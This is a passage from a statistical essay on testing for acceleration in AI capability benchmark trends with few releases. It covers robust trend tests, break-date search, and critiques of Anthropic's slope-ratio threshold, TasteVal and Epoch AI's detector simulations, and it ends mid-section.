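A bootstrap takes the test's cut-off from artificial series instead of from theory. The forecaster builds many series that satisfy the null hypothesis, runs the same test on each, and checks how often the result is at least as extreme as the result from the real data.

A block bootstrap simulates noise by cutting the residuals into blocks of consecutive values, drawing blocks at random and joining them. This preserves autocorrelation within blocks but not across the joins. With blocks of three, two thirds of neighbouring pairs come from the same block, so the method understates autocorrelation by about as much as Newey–West with $M=3$. Longer blocks would preserve more of it, but ten residuals provide only two non-overlapping blocks of five to draw from.

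In a model-based bootstrap, the forecaster generates noise from a fitted model such as AR(1). The artificial series have no joins between blocks, and the method handles the small sample correctly except that the noise has the estimated carry-over $\hat\rho$ instead of the true $\rho$. If $\hat\rho$ is too low, the artificial series wander too little. Assuming a value for $\rho$ avoids this problem, and the method then becomes an ordinary simulation of the test.

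Applied to the slope of the invented series, the corrections give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 10.6 |
| Newey–West, $M=3$ | 0.31 | 9.4 |
| AR(1) bootstrap with $\hat\rho=0.47$ | 0.37 | 7.8 |
| Effective sample size with $\hat\rho=0.47$ | 0.45 | 6.4 |
| Average step, assuming a random walk | 0.77 | 3.7 |

All the estimated corrections fall well short of the random-walk figure, and the data cannot rule out a random walk.

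### Unit-root tests

Economists often begin by testing which kind of noise their data contain. In a unit-root test, the null hypothesis is a random walk with drift, and the alternative is noise around a line. The basic version regresses each score on the previous score and the date. If the coefficient on the previous score is far enough below 1, the test rejects the random walk.

The estimated coefficient has to be very far below 1 to reject a random walk, because it is biased downward, like $\hat\rho$. Van Giersbergen quotes the standard table for 100 observations of a random walk, where 5% of estimates fall below 0.79. The threshold's distance below 1 grows roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so with 20 releases the threshold would be near zero. Noise with a true $\rho$ of 0.5 has an average estimate of 0.3 at that length, so the test would usually fail to reject a random walk.

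More powerful versions exist, but they also need long series. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) simulated a widely used one, DF-GLS, which rejected the random walk in 37% of series with $\rho=0.9$ and 100 observations, and in 99% of those with 300. Twenty releases with $\rho=0.5$ have the same product $n(1-\rho)$ as the 100-observation series, so the test would reject the random walk perhaps one time in three, and less often with ten releases. A forecaster who fails to reject a random walk in a capability series has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the noise fades.

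### Tests designed for both kinds of noise

Because the type of noise is hard to identify, some econometricians have built trend tests meant to keep their nominal false positive rate whichever type is present.

Vogelsang (1998), in *Trend Function Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Serial Correlation*, did this by shrinking the t statistic when the noise looks like a random walk. The test computes a t statistic from the running totals of the scores and multiplies it by $e^{-cJ}$, where

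$$J=\frac{\text{SSR}_{\text{line}}-\text{SSR}_{\text{polynomial}}}{\text{SSR}_{\text{polynomial}}}$$

compares the squared residuals of a straight line with those of a ninth-degree polynomial. A random walk wanders, so the polynomial fits it much better and $J$ is large. If the noise fades, $J$ goes to zero in a long series and the t statistic is unchanged. The constant $c$ makes a single cut-off correct in both cases. Bunzel and Vogelsang kept this factor but used a t statistic based on the long-run variance, which has more power.

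A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it passes exactly through any ten scores, $J$ is infinite and the test can never reject. With independent noise, Bunzel and Vogelsang's version would typically shrink the t statistic to about a thousandth of its size with 12 releases, about a third with 20 and about four fifths with 50. They also offer a variant that replaces $J$ with a statistic due to Breitung, which uses running totals of the residuals and needs no polynomial, but they simulated no series shorter than 50 observations.

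Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor's *A simple, robust and powerful test of the trend hypothesis* (2007) takes a weighted average of two t statistics:

$$z_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,z_0+\lambda\,z_1,\qquad \lambda=\exp\!\left[-0.00025\left(\frac{\text{DF-GLS}}{\text{KPSS}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_0$ is the slope of the fitted line divided by a standard error for noise that fades, and $z_1$ is the average step divided by a standard error for a random walk. The null hypothesis of KPSS is that the noise fades, which is the opposite of the DF-GLS null. In a long series, $\lambda$ settles near 0 or 1, so the test uses the better statistic. With ten independent departures, typical values are roughly −3.5 for DF-GLS and 0.07 for KPSS, which puts $\lambda$ near one half, so the test mixes the two statistics even in the simplest case.

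Perron and Yabu (2009), in *Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component*, start from GLS. They estimate $\rho$ from the residuals of the fitted line and set it to exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough, which means within $1/\sqrt n$ in the version that later simulations used. For 20 releases the estimate must exceed 0.78, but van Giersbergen's formula gives an average of about 0.7 for a true random walk, where $\rho$ is 1. Perron and Yabu recommend a modified estimate that reduces this bias.

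The shortest published simulations we found for these tests use series of 50 or 100 observations. The table shows false positive rates for one-sided tests, which should be 5%, from Bunzel and Vogelsang (50 observations) and from Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2014), *Robust Tests for a Linear Trend with an Application to Equity Indices* (100 observations). The last column is for a random walk plus independent measurement error about as large as each step of the walk. Of the three noise models, this may be the closest to a capability series.

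| Test | Observations | AR(1), $\rho=0.9$ | Random walk | Random walk plus measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelsang | 50 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Bunzel and Vogelsang, with $J$ | 50 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Bunzel and Vogelsang, Breitung variant | 50 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Vogelsang | 100 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor | 100 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Perron and Yabu | 100 | 3.8% | 8.9% | 12.0% |

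Most of these rates are far lower than those of an uncorrected test. Measurement error raises them because it makes a random walk look like noise around a line. When measurement error is about 4.5 times as large as the lasting shocks, the rates at 100 observations are 10% for the Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor test, 16% for the Perron and Yabu test and 22% for the Vogelsang test.

Vogelsang's test has a better false positive rate under a pure random walk, but lower power. Astill and colleagues found that when the noise was a random walk, Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor's test detected real trends most often, closely followed by Perron and Yabu's. Both still detected trends more often than Vogelsang's after Astill and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs to equalise the false positive rates. With $\rho$ between 0.85 and 0.95, no test was best for every size of trend.

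Tests that correct for autocorrelation can still produce too many false positives when a series starts far from its trend. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009) studied this case in *The Impact of the Initial Condition on Robust Tests*, using noise that is persistent but fades. The false positive rate of their own 2007 test reached about 40%, and that of a modified version about 50%. Perron and Yabu's test behaves like the 2007 test in long series. Only Bunzel and Vogelsang's test never exceeded its nominal rate, though it often missed real trends. Economists face this problem when they start a series just after a war or an oil shock, and an AI forecaster could face it by starting with a famous release. Harvey and colleagues recommend dropping some early observations, but that would leave a forecaster with ten releases too little data.

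These tests also have versions for detecting a change of slope. Perron and Yabu's *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* extends their method to breaks at known or unknown dates, and *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* does the same for the weighted average. These versions have to estimate persistence after fitting a break as well as a line, so the bias in $\hat\rho$ is likely to hurt them more.

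### Choosing a method for 10, 20 or 50 models

With ten models, none of the estimated corrections is reliable. The best choice is to assume that shocks are lasting and test the steps, meaning the changes in score from one release to the next. A question about the pace of progress calls for a test of the average step, and a question about acceleration at a date fixed in advance calls for a test of the difference between the average steps before and after that date. If the releases are equally spaced and the shocks are normally distributed, this test has a false positive rate of exactly 5% under a random walk, even in a series this short. The rate is lower if the noise fades or the scores contain measurement error. It can exceed 5% if several successive steps share a temporary burst of progress, because the steps are then positively correlated.

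Because the comparison of steps has so little power at this length, it is useful mainly for checking a claimed acceleration.

With twenty models, the comparison of steps is still the safest main test. A forecaster who thinks the noise fades can add GLS with $\rho$ fixed in advance at, say, 0.5 and then 0.8. When the assumed $\rho$ is right, GLS has the correct error rate at any series length, so the forecaster can report how much persistence would make the acceleration insignificant. This is more informative than a single p-value based on an estimated $\rho$, because the estimate could be off by 0.2 or more in either direction even after bias correction.

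With fifty models, tests designed for both kinds of noise become usable for the slope. The Breitung variant of Bunzel and Vogelsang's test has the best record at that length, with a false positive rate of at most about 5% without measurement error and 8% with a moderate amount. GLS with an estimated $\rho$ is reasonable only if there is a good argument that departures from the trend fade within a few releases. But at one frontier model a quarter, a series of fifty would take more than twelve years, and it would help little to reach fifty by adding models that never led the field or several from the same month.

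## The choice of start date, break date and end date

The comparison of average steps has the right false positive rate only if the forecaster fixes the start, break and end dates in advance. In practice, people often choose all three after looking at the plot.

### Where the series starts

An early start adds years, which make the slope more precise, but those years may belong to a period with a different pace. Leaving noise aside, the slope of a line through releases spread evenly over $T$ years is a weighted average of the pace $b(t)$ at each moment:

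$$\hat b=\int_0^T w(t)\,b(t)\,dt,\qquad w(t)=\frac{6\,t\,(T-t)}{T^3}$$

The weight is largest in the middle of the window and zero at both ends. In a three-year window, the middle year gets 48% of the weight and the years on either side 26% each. A first year slower than the other two therefore lowers the slope by about a quarter of the difference in pace.

Suppose an index has quarterly releases and independent noise of 2 points, and its current pace has held for the last eight releases. The forecaster can use only those eight or add older releases from a slower period. The total error below is the root-mean-square error, which combines the standard error and the bias. All three are in points a year.

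| Releases kept | Standard error | Total error if the old pace was 2 lower | Total error if it was 4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 2.23 |

Adding four older releases to the window makes the estimate of the current trend more accurate if the pace changed little, but less accurate if it changed a lot. The regression's reported standard error shrinks in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

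A baseline that starts too early also produces false accelerations. If the pace rose from 6 to 10 points a year and then stayed there, the average slope over all 16 releases is 7.8, and another year at 10 points will look like a speed-up of 28%. A test may well reject the single line, correctly, but the change happened two years before the date the forecaster has in mind.

Anthropic's threshold partly avoids this problem because it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate instead of the average. The fastest of several earlier stretches was probably fast partly by chance, so this rule errs towards missing accelerations.

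### Searching for the break

In the invented series of ten scores, the average steps before and after quarter 5 differed with a t statistic of 1.35 and a p-value of 22%. If the forecaster moves the break one quarter later, the averages become 1.8 and 5.0 points, the t statistic rises to 2.48 and the p-value falls to 4%. These are the F statistics (here the squares of the t statistics) for every date that leaves at least two steps on each side:

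| Break at quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

For a date fixed in advance, the 5% cut-off is 5.6, so the break at quarter 6 is significant. But a forecaster who picked quarter 6 from this table had six chances to find a significant break. If each date has a 4% chance of an F this large, the chance that at least one date reaches it could be as high as 25%. The true figure is lower because the six comparisons share most of their data.

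The sup-F test takes the search into account. For each allowed break date $k$ it computes

$$F(k)=\frac{(\text{SSR}_0-\text{SSR}_k)/q}{\text{SSR}_k/(n-p)}$$

where $\text{SSR}_0$ is the sum of squared residuals without a break, $\text{SSR}_k$ the sum with a break at $k$, $q$ the number of coefficients that the break lets change, and $p$ the number of coefficients fitted with the break. For a single date this is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. The sup-F statistic is the largest $F(k)$, and the forecaster compares it with the values that the largest F would take if there were no break.

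The econometrician Donald Andrews published the cut-offs in 1993. They depend on the trimming, which is the share of the series at each end where the test does not allow a break. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the approximate 5% cut-offs are:

| Trimming at each end | Cut-off for F | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (date fixed in advance) | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 2.8 |
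| 15% | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 3.1 |

A forecaster who searches the middle 70% of a series and still uses the critical value of 3.84 will report a false break roughly 40% of the time. Correcting for the search also reduces the test's power. For an 80% chance of detection, a change has to be 2.8 standard errors if the date is fixed in advance, and about 3.8 if the forecaster has to search for it. Beaulieu and colleagues faced this loss of power in the temperature records.

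Trimming is necessary because the cut-off grows without limit as the allowed break dates approach the ends of the series. A break near either end leaves a segment of only a few observations, whose average is almost independent of the averages of the longer segments already tested. Each halving of the shortest allowed segment therefore adds about as many new chances of a false positive as the previous halving did.

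With 12 releases, 15% trimming is less than two releases, so it can leave only two on one side of the break, and a line fits any two points exactly. Short series therefore also need a minimum count, such as three models on each side. This is awkward in AI forecasting because the newest models, which people most want to test, fall in the trimmed zone.

Andrews's cut-offs assume that the explanatory variables don't trend. A test for a change in the average step meets this condition, but a test for a broken line does not, because its explanatory variable is the date. For a broken line, the forecaster has to simulate the cut-off. Even after correcting for the search, the result depends on the noise model. Fitting separate lines to the ten invented scores, with at least three scores on each side of the break, gives a largest F of 22.6, again with quarter 6 as the last one before the break. Five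 break dates were possible, and with independent noise the chance of an F this large at any of them is below 1%. The test for a change in the average step gives an F of 6.1 at the same break, which is below all of Andrews's sup-F cut-offs. Correcting for the search therefore removes the significance if shocks last, but makes little difference if they don't.

### Where the series ends

People tend to test for an acceleration just after a model has surprised them, so they select series whose newest point is high. If the noise is independent, about one in five runs of ten releases will include a model more than two standard deviations above the trend by chance. A forecaster who tests only at those moments, but computes the p-value as though the date were chosen arbitrarily, will often find accelerations that aren't real.

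Repeating the test at every release has a similar effect. Suppose the earlier pace is known, the true pace never changes, and after each new release the forecaster runs a 5% test on the average step. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm, assuming a random walk with evenly spaced releases and shocks of known size.

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
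| Break date stays fixed and the later segment grows | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Break date moves to the latest release each time | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

The rates rise more slowly with a fixed break date because each test reuses most of the previous test's data. They still approach 100% if the testing never stops. Statisticians who monitor clinical trials deal with this by setting the number of tests in advance and raising the cut-off. With a fixed break date, a cut-off of 2.41 instead of 1.96 keeps the overall rate at 5% for five tests, and 2.56 does so for ten.

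### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic's test for acceleration requires choosing a start date, a break date and an end date. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of Epoch's index that adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The test fits two straight lines to the AECI scores of Anthropic's frontier models and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It repeats this with the break date set at each of the three models before the newest. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

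With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The frontier had nine models, and the later segment had two to four of them, counting the model at the break. The highest ratio of later to earlier pace therefore comes from a single step between two models that Anthropic announced 61 days apart. TasteVal, a benchmark discussed below, requires at least three models on each side of a break, which would have excluded this break date.

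The slope between two scores has a standard error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the time between them in years. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview's score a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8, which suggests a $\sigma$ of about 1.7 points. Over 61 days, the standard error is then 14 points a year, nearly as large as the earlier pace.

If the pace had stayed at 15.7 and the two errors were independent, a new record after 61 days would produce a slope ratio of 2 or more by chance about one time in six, and a ratio of 4.3 or more less than one time in a thousand. Anthropic's intervals are probably too narrow, though, because they come from refitting the index to random 80% subsamples of the benchmarks. For something like an average, subsamples that large vary only about half as much as fresh sets of benchmarks would. Doubling $\sigma$ to correct for this raises the two probabilities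 to about 40% and 5%. Errors shared by both models would lower them again, and Anthropic notes that the earlier trend had been steady, which also supports the smaller $\sigma$. Mythos Preview was probably well above the trend, but one model is not enough to tell whether the pace had changed or the level had jumped once.

The slope also depends on how the models are dated. Anthropic dates the model by its announcement on 7 April, but staff had an early version from 24 February, only 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. The same step over 19 days would be three times as steep. A fair comparison would date every model by its first internal use, but Anthropic has not published those dates.

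*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic set the scale in its April analysis using the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrected this in its next system card. The error did not affect the ratio of the two slopes, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, which is a good way to test a series that ends on a striking result. It refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it comes out. If most had, the ratio for Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic described the check but did not publish its result. With nine frontier models, the check would have been weak anyway. If calculating a ratio requires four earlier models, only five models can be tested. With a constant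 trend and evenly spaced releases, the newest of those five would have the largest ratio about one time in five.

### What later models did to the trend

Later models provide a cleaner test, because the break date and the rival slopes were documented before those models came out. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Anthropic put it 1.0 point above the line through the earlier frontier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a record, and it did not set one.

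Under that rule, after an unusually high score, models that return to the old trend don't count until the trend has caught up with that score. The earlier line in that analysis rose by 13.6 points a year, so a score 5.8 points above it would exclude on-trend models for five months. A lucky record could support an apparent acceleration throughout that time.

Claude Mythos 5 did enter the calculation. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, against 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview. The system card already included results from June 2026, so at least 55 days had passed since April. The paces from the April analysis make different predictions for a gap that long:

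| Pace since Mythos Preview | Predicted gain in 55 days |
|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year (no change) | 2.3 |
| 28.8 points a year | 4.3 |
| 67.4 points a year | 10.2 |
| Measured gain | 2.4 |

The steepest slope was clearly wrong as a forecast. The intervals around both scores extend several points in each direction, so the data don't exclude 28.8. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 lay on the old trend line, shifted up by the jump at Mythos Preview, and that compounding acceleration would have put it further from the line.

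Claude Opus 5 then scored 162.1, the highest AECI yet, but Anthropic plotted it as a non-frontier model, which left the slope ratio unchanged, and described it as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. By that standard Mythos 5 might not have qualified either, since its interval overlapped heavily with that of Mythos Preview. Under the rule in the April card, a model only had to advance the frontier to qualify. Deciding case by case which models count gives a forecaster another way to influence the result, even unintentionally.

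For Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 162.0 and called Opus 5 the previous frontier. It interpreted the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that had shifted the whole line. By then it had refitted the index, which lowered Mythos 5 by 1.8 points and Opus 5 by 1.4. These revisions are larger than the gaps between the three models. They are harmless if they move every score equally, but it is hard to calibrate a test that is repeated on a series whose scores change between tests.

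METR reached a different conclusion in November, using the same index. Its baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz notes, and its later segment began that month. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

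The earlier break date accounts for part of the disagreement with Anthropic. The weights for the fitted slope also show that a one-time jump of $J$ points at time $s$ adds $J\,w(s)$ to the slope, or $1.5\,J/T$ in the middle of the window. Mythos Preview came halfway through the year that began in October 2025. With releases spread evenly over that year, a jump of 5.8 points would add 8.7 points a year to the slope, raising it from 13.6 to 22.3. The slope ratio would then be 1.6 even if the underlying pace had never changed. METR can rule this out only by using the scores of unreleased models.

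When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 later in November, it again decided that its threshold for dramatic acceleration had not been met. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

### The break in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a proper search for a break date. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model proposes experiments on eight research tasks, and a separate coding agent, which is the same for every model, carries them out. The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

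The trend covers 17 models, from GPT-4 at 0.03 to Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.30. Jaffe and Sherburn kept models that were at the general frontier when they came out, whether or not they set a record on TasteVal. GPT-5.4 stayed in the fit although it scored 0.21, lower than GPT-5.2's 0.28. Models that scored below earlier ones could therefore lower the later slope, which Anthropic's rule prevents.

The search covered every release date that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier on the two sides, and took the largest F-statistic. Jaffe and Sherburn did the same for a performance multiplier, which is based on the model's final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how quickly the model reached them.

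| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the largest F | 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 11 December 2025 |
| sup-F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value allowing for the search | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

For the performance multiplier, the strength of the evidence for a break depends heavily on whether the test accounts for the search for a break date. With 17 models and two lines, an F of 7.2 has a p-value of 0.008 if the date is fixed in advance, which most readers would call a clear break. Allowing for the roughly dozen possible dates raises the p-value to 0.12. This is not good evidence of a constant trend, because a real but smaller change could easily produce the same result. Two lines also leave less than half of the squared residuals that one line leaves, and the best break date is the same as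 for the compute multiplier.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated these p-values with a bootstrap. They fitted a single line, drew 3,000 artificial series from its residuals and repeated the whole search on each, which accounts for the choice of date, the trimming and the small sample without Andrews's tables. Fewer than 3 of the 3,000 series reached 26.5.

But this procedure doesn't preserve autocorrelation unless the residuals were drawn in blocks, which Jaffe and Sherburn don't mention. Drawing residuals one at a time scatters them among the release dates, so the artificial noise is independent even if the real noise was not. Jaffe and Sherburn observe that the residuals from the single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they would be if the trend really bent, but noise whose autocorrelation fades slowly often leaves the same pattern.

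By a rough calculation, this could matter a great deal. If the noise were a random walk, the reported standard error for a change of slope halfway through 17 releases would be too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.6\,n}$, or 3.2, which inflates F by a factor of about ten. An F of 26.5 would then fall to about 2.7, below even the cut-off of 3.8 for a break date fixed in advance. This is only a guide, because the formula assumes evenly spaced releases and a change of slope only. A pure random walk is also a pessimistic assumption here. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.28, 0.21 and 0.47, and such zigzags suggest that much of the scatter is temporary. The result would be more convincing if the search had also been run on artificial series with a $\rho$ of 0.5 or 0.8.

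To test how precisely the data locate the break, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break date again each time. It fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and on that of GPT-5.4 in 20%. In most of the other draws it fell on a nearby release, usually Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. Letting the date vary widened the interval for the later doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. Forecasters who quote the pace after a break they found by searching should use an interval that includes this uncertainty about the date. Even that interval covers only measurement error, because resampling tasks and runs does not account for how the results would have differed if laboratories had released different models.

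The slope before the break is much less certain. Six models cover the two and a half years before GPT-5.2, and the interval for their doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. The point estimates give a slope ratio of 4.7, but the intervals are compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to a far larger one.

The separate lines allow a jump in scores as well as a change of slope, and a jump may have occurred. Opus 4.5 scored 0.12, and GPT-5.2 scored more than twice that 17 days later. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced the two lines to meet, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, so the faster pace doesn't depend on how they treated the jump. Using each model's ECI score instead of its release date as the explanatory variable reduced the sup-F to 14.5 (p = 0.003) and left the break at GPT-5.2. Part of the bend therefore seems to reflect faster general progress, while the rest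 is specific to this benchmark.

They also tested the end date by leaving out the two newest models. The peak F then exceeded its 5% cut-off in 82% of the draws, compared with at least 91% under every other variation they tried, and the median doubling time after the break was 3.0 months instead of 2.7. The apparent acceleration in TasteVal therefore depends much less on its newest models than Anthropic's did in April, when a single model produced the whole effect.

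## Simulations of acceleration detectors

A forecaster can measure a detector's error rates by running it on artificial series and counting its mistakes. The TasteVal bootstrap measured false alarms but not how often the search would find a real break. For AI capability data, the fullest attempt is the 2025 work by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who measured both how quickly their detector flags a real speed-up and how often it flags one that isn't there.

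### Building an acceleration and looking for it

The simulation starts with a true capability trend that rises linearly until a chosen date, when its slope increases by a chosen multiple. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original pace throughout. In Ho and colleagues' example, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and the acceleration begins in 2027. Each model's capability equals the trend plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Each model takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95% because they are not very informative about ability.

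The detector uses only the remaining scores. It first fits all the capabilities, difficulties and benchmark slopes together, using the same logistic equation as the real index. It then fits a two-piece line to the frontier models, choosing the break date from the data, and counts a detection if the ratio of the line's later slope to its earlier one exceeds a threshold. Ho and colleagues don't state the threshold for the simulations, but they used 2 on the real data, where a ratio of 1.95 narrowly missed it.

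With noise at its baseline level and every model speeding up, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Three other results describe what affects this delay:

- Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline lengthened the delay 4.1-fold on average.
- Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.
- The size of the acceleration hardly mattered. The detector found fourfold and eightfold speed-ups about as quickly as a doubling, which surprised Ho and colleagues.

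Ho and colleagues then ran the detector on data with no acceleration. It detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise level and the observation window. Even the best setting had nearly three times the false positive rate of an ordinary 5% test. They concluded that the detector is useful for flagging possible accelerations, which other evidence should confirm. They called the method ad hoc and suggested borrowing better ones from research on time series and sequential testing.

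Epoch AI repeated the two-to-three-month figure in its public summary but left out the false positive rate. Someone who read only the summary would think the detector much more reliable than it is. The omission matters because others want to base decisions on such detections. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that faster progress could call for extra safety measures whatever its cause, and Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic thought its threshold had not been met but was less confident than before, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

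### Why a ratio threshold has no fixed false positive rate

A t test adjusts for the size of the noise, because noisier scores raise the standard error. Since a slope ratio has no such adjustment, a ratio of 2 counts as a detection whether it comes from fifty precise scores or three noisy ones.

For a break date fixed in advance and independent noise, the chance that the estimated ratio exceeds a threshold $R$ is approximately

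$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r-R)\,b}{\sqrt{V_2+R^2V_1}}\right)$$

where $b$ is the earlier pace, $r$ is the true slope ratio, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the two fitted slopes. Setting $r=1$ gives the false positive rate. It depends on the variances, and so on the noise, the number of releases and the time they cover.

Take the invented index from the discussion of power, with a pace of 8 points a year, noise of 2 points and eight quarterly releases before the break. With a threshold of 2, the rule reports an acceleration this often:

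| Releases after the break | No change | Pace doubles | Pace quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 50% | 92% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 3% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 50% | Nearly 100% |

With four later releases, doubling the noise raises the false positive rate from 3% to 18%, and doubling it again raises the rate to about a third.

In the middle column, the threshold equals the true ratio, so the estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it, and more data doesn't change this. A forecaster who wants to detect doublings reliably with a ratio rule therefore has to set the threshold below 2, which produces more false alarms.

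The most likely reason a rule like this could find doublings "reliably" within three months is that it had several chances. Suppose the forecaster computes the ratio after the second, third and fourth later releases, and announces an acceleration the first time it exceeds 2. The rule then catches a true doubling 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a single check at the fourth release. But it also raises a false alarm 29% of the time, compared with 3% for the single check. Most of these false alarms come from the first check, which makes the rule fast but relies on a very uncertain later slope, estimated from only two scores.

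Ho and colleagues don't say whether they counted the first crossing as the detection, so this is an inference, but two of their results fit it. First, if half of all doublings cross the threshold at the first opportunity, a larger acceleration can't be detected much sooner, which would explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little. Second, a single comparison with symmetric noise can't have a false positive rate above 50%, because a ratio whose true value is 1 will usually come out below 2. The reported maximum of 54% must therefore come from either repeated checks or some part of the procedure that favours steep later slopes.

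A longer "observation window" lowers the false positive rate if the detector makes one comparison at the end, but gives the detector more chances to be wrong if it checks repeatedly. Ho and colleagues report only a range of false positive rates, from 14% to 54%. They say in a footnote that the appendix analyzes false positives in detail, but it doesn't, so a forecaster can't look up the rate for a particular noise level and window.

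### How much easier the simulated data are

The simulation produces many more frontier models a year than the real data contain. With 60 models a year and the example's settings, a rough calculation suggests that about one model in five would set a record, or around eleven a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later fitted a two-piece line to the real index using 17 frontier models from four years, or about four a year.

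The example's noise of 0.05 units also looks too small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the simulation's scale and 20 points apart on Epoch's public index, so 0.05 units is about 1.2 points. The 17 real frontier models scatter around Epoch AI's two-piece line by about 3 points, though some of that scatter comes from poorly measured models from 2021 and 2022. Ho and colleagues don't say that 0.05 was their baseline, but if it was, the real noise is closer to two and a half times that.

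With independent noise and a steady release rate, the slope's standard error is proportional to $\sigma/T^{1.5}$, so the time needed to reach a given precision grows as $\sigma^{2/3}$. An eightfold increase in noise should multiply the delay by $8^{2/3}=4$, close to the 4.1 that Ho and colleagues measured. By the same formula, noise of two and a half times the baseline and four frontier models a year would together lengthen the delay from two or three months to roughly five to seven.

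At the example's pace of 0.35 units a year, three months of doubled progress puts the frontier 0.09 units above the old line, or about 2 points on the public index. In December 2025, Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 149 to 157, an 8-point range. When scores are this uncertain, a detector that responds to a 2-point gain between models will also respond to many gains that are only noise.

Several less obvious features of the design favour the detector. The fit uses the same logistic curve that generated the scores, so it avoids the errors that arise when real benchmarks don't follow that curve. The simulated acceleration is a sharp bend, which is the shape the two-piece line assumes. Epoch AI points out that real accelerations may be gradual. If the pace took a year to double, progress over the first three months would average only 12.5% above the old pace, which would leave almost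 nothing to detect.

The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. The main text gives accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times and a narrow scenario in which 25% of models speed up, while the appendix gives 2.5 and 5 times and 10% of models. The appendix also lists tests with 40 to 120 models and 2 to 10 benchmarks a year, but Ho and colleagues report no results broken down by either number. The appendix bases the simulated pace on the real 0.55 units a year, but its example values (a gain of 3.5 units in ten years) imply 0.35. The printed equation for capability adds noise only before the acceleration. If the program did the same, the later slope would be unrealistically easy to estimate, but the equation may just be misprinted.

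### What persistent noise would do to the detector

Ho and colleagues drew the noise in these simulations independently for each model. They did not simulate departures from the trend that persist from one model to the next, so the effect of persistence on their detector has to be inferred.

It would probably make the false positive rate worse and, above all, harder to reduce by waiting. Suppose the invented index follows a random walk with drift, with the same pace of 8 points a year and lasting shocks of 2 points a quarter. The forecaster fits separate lines to the two sides of a fixed break and again uses a threshold of 2. These are the false positive rates:

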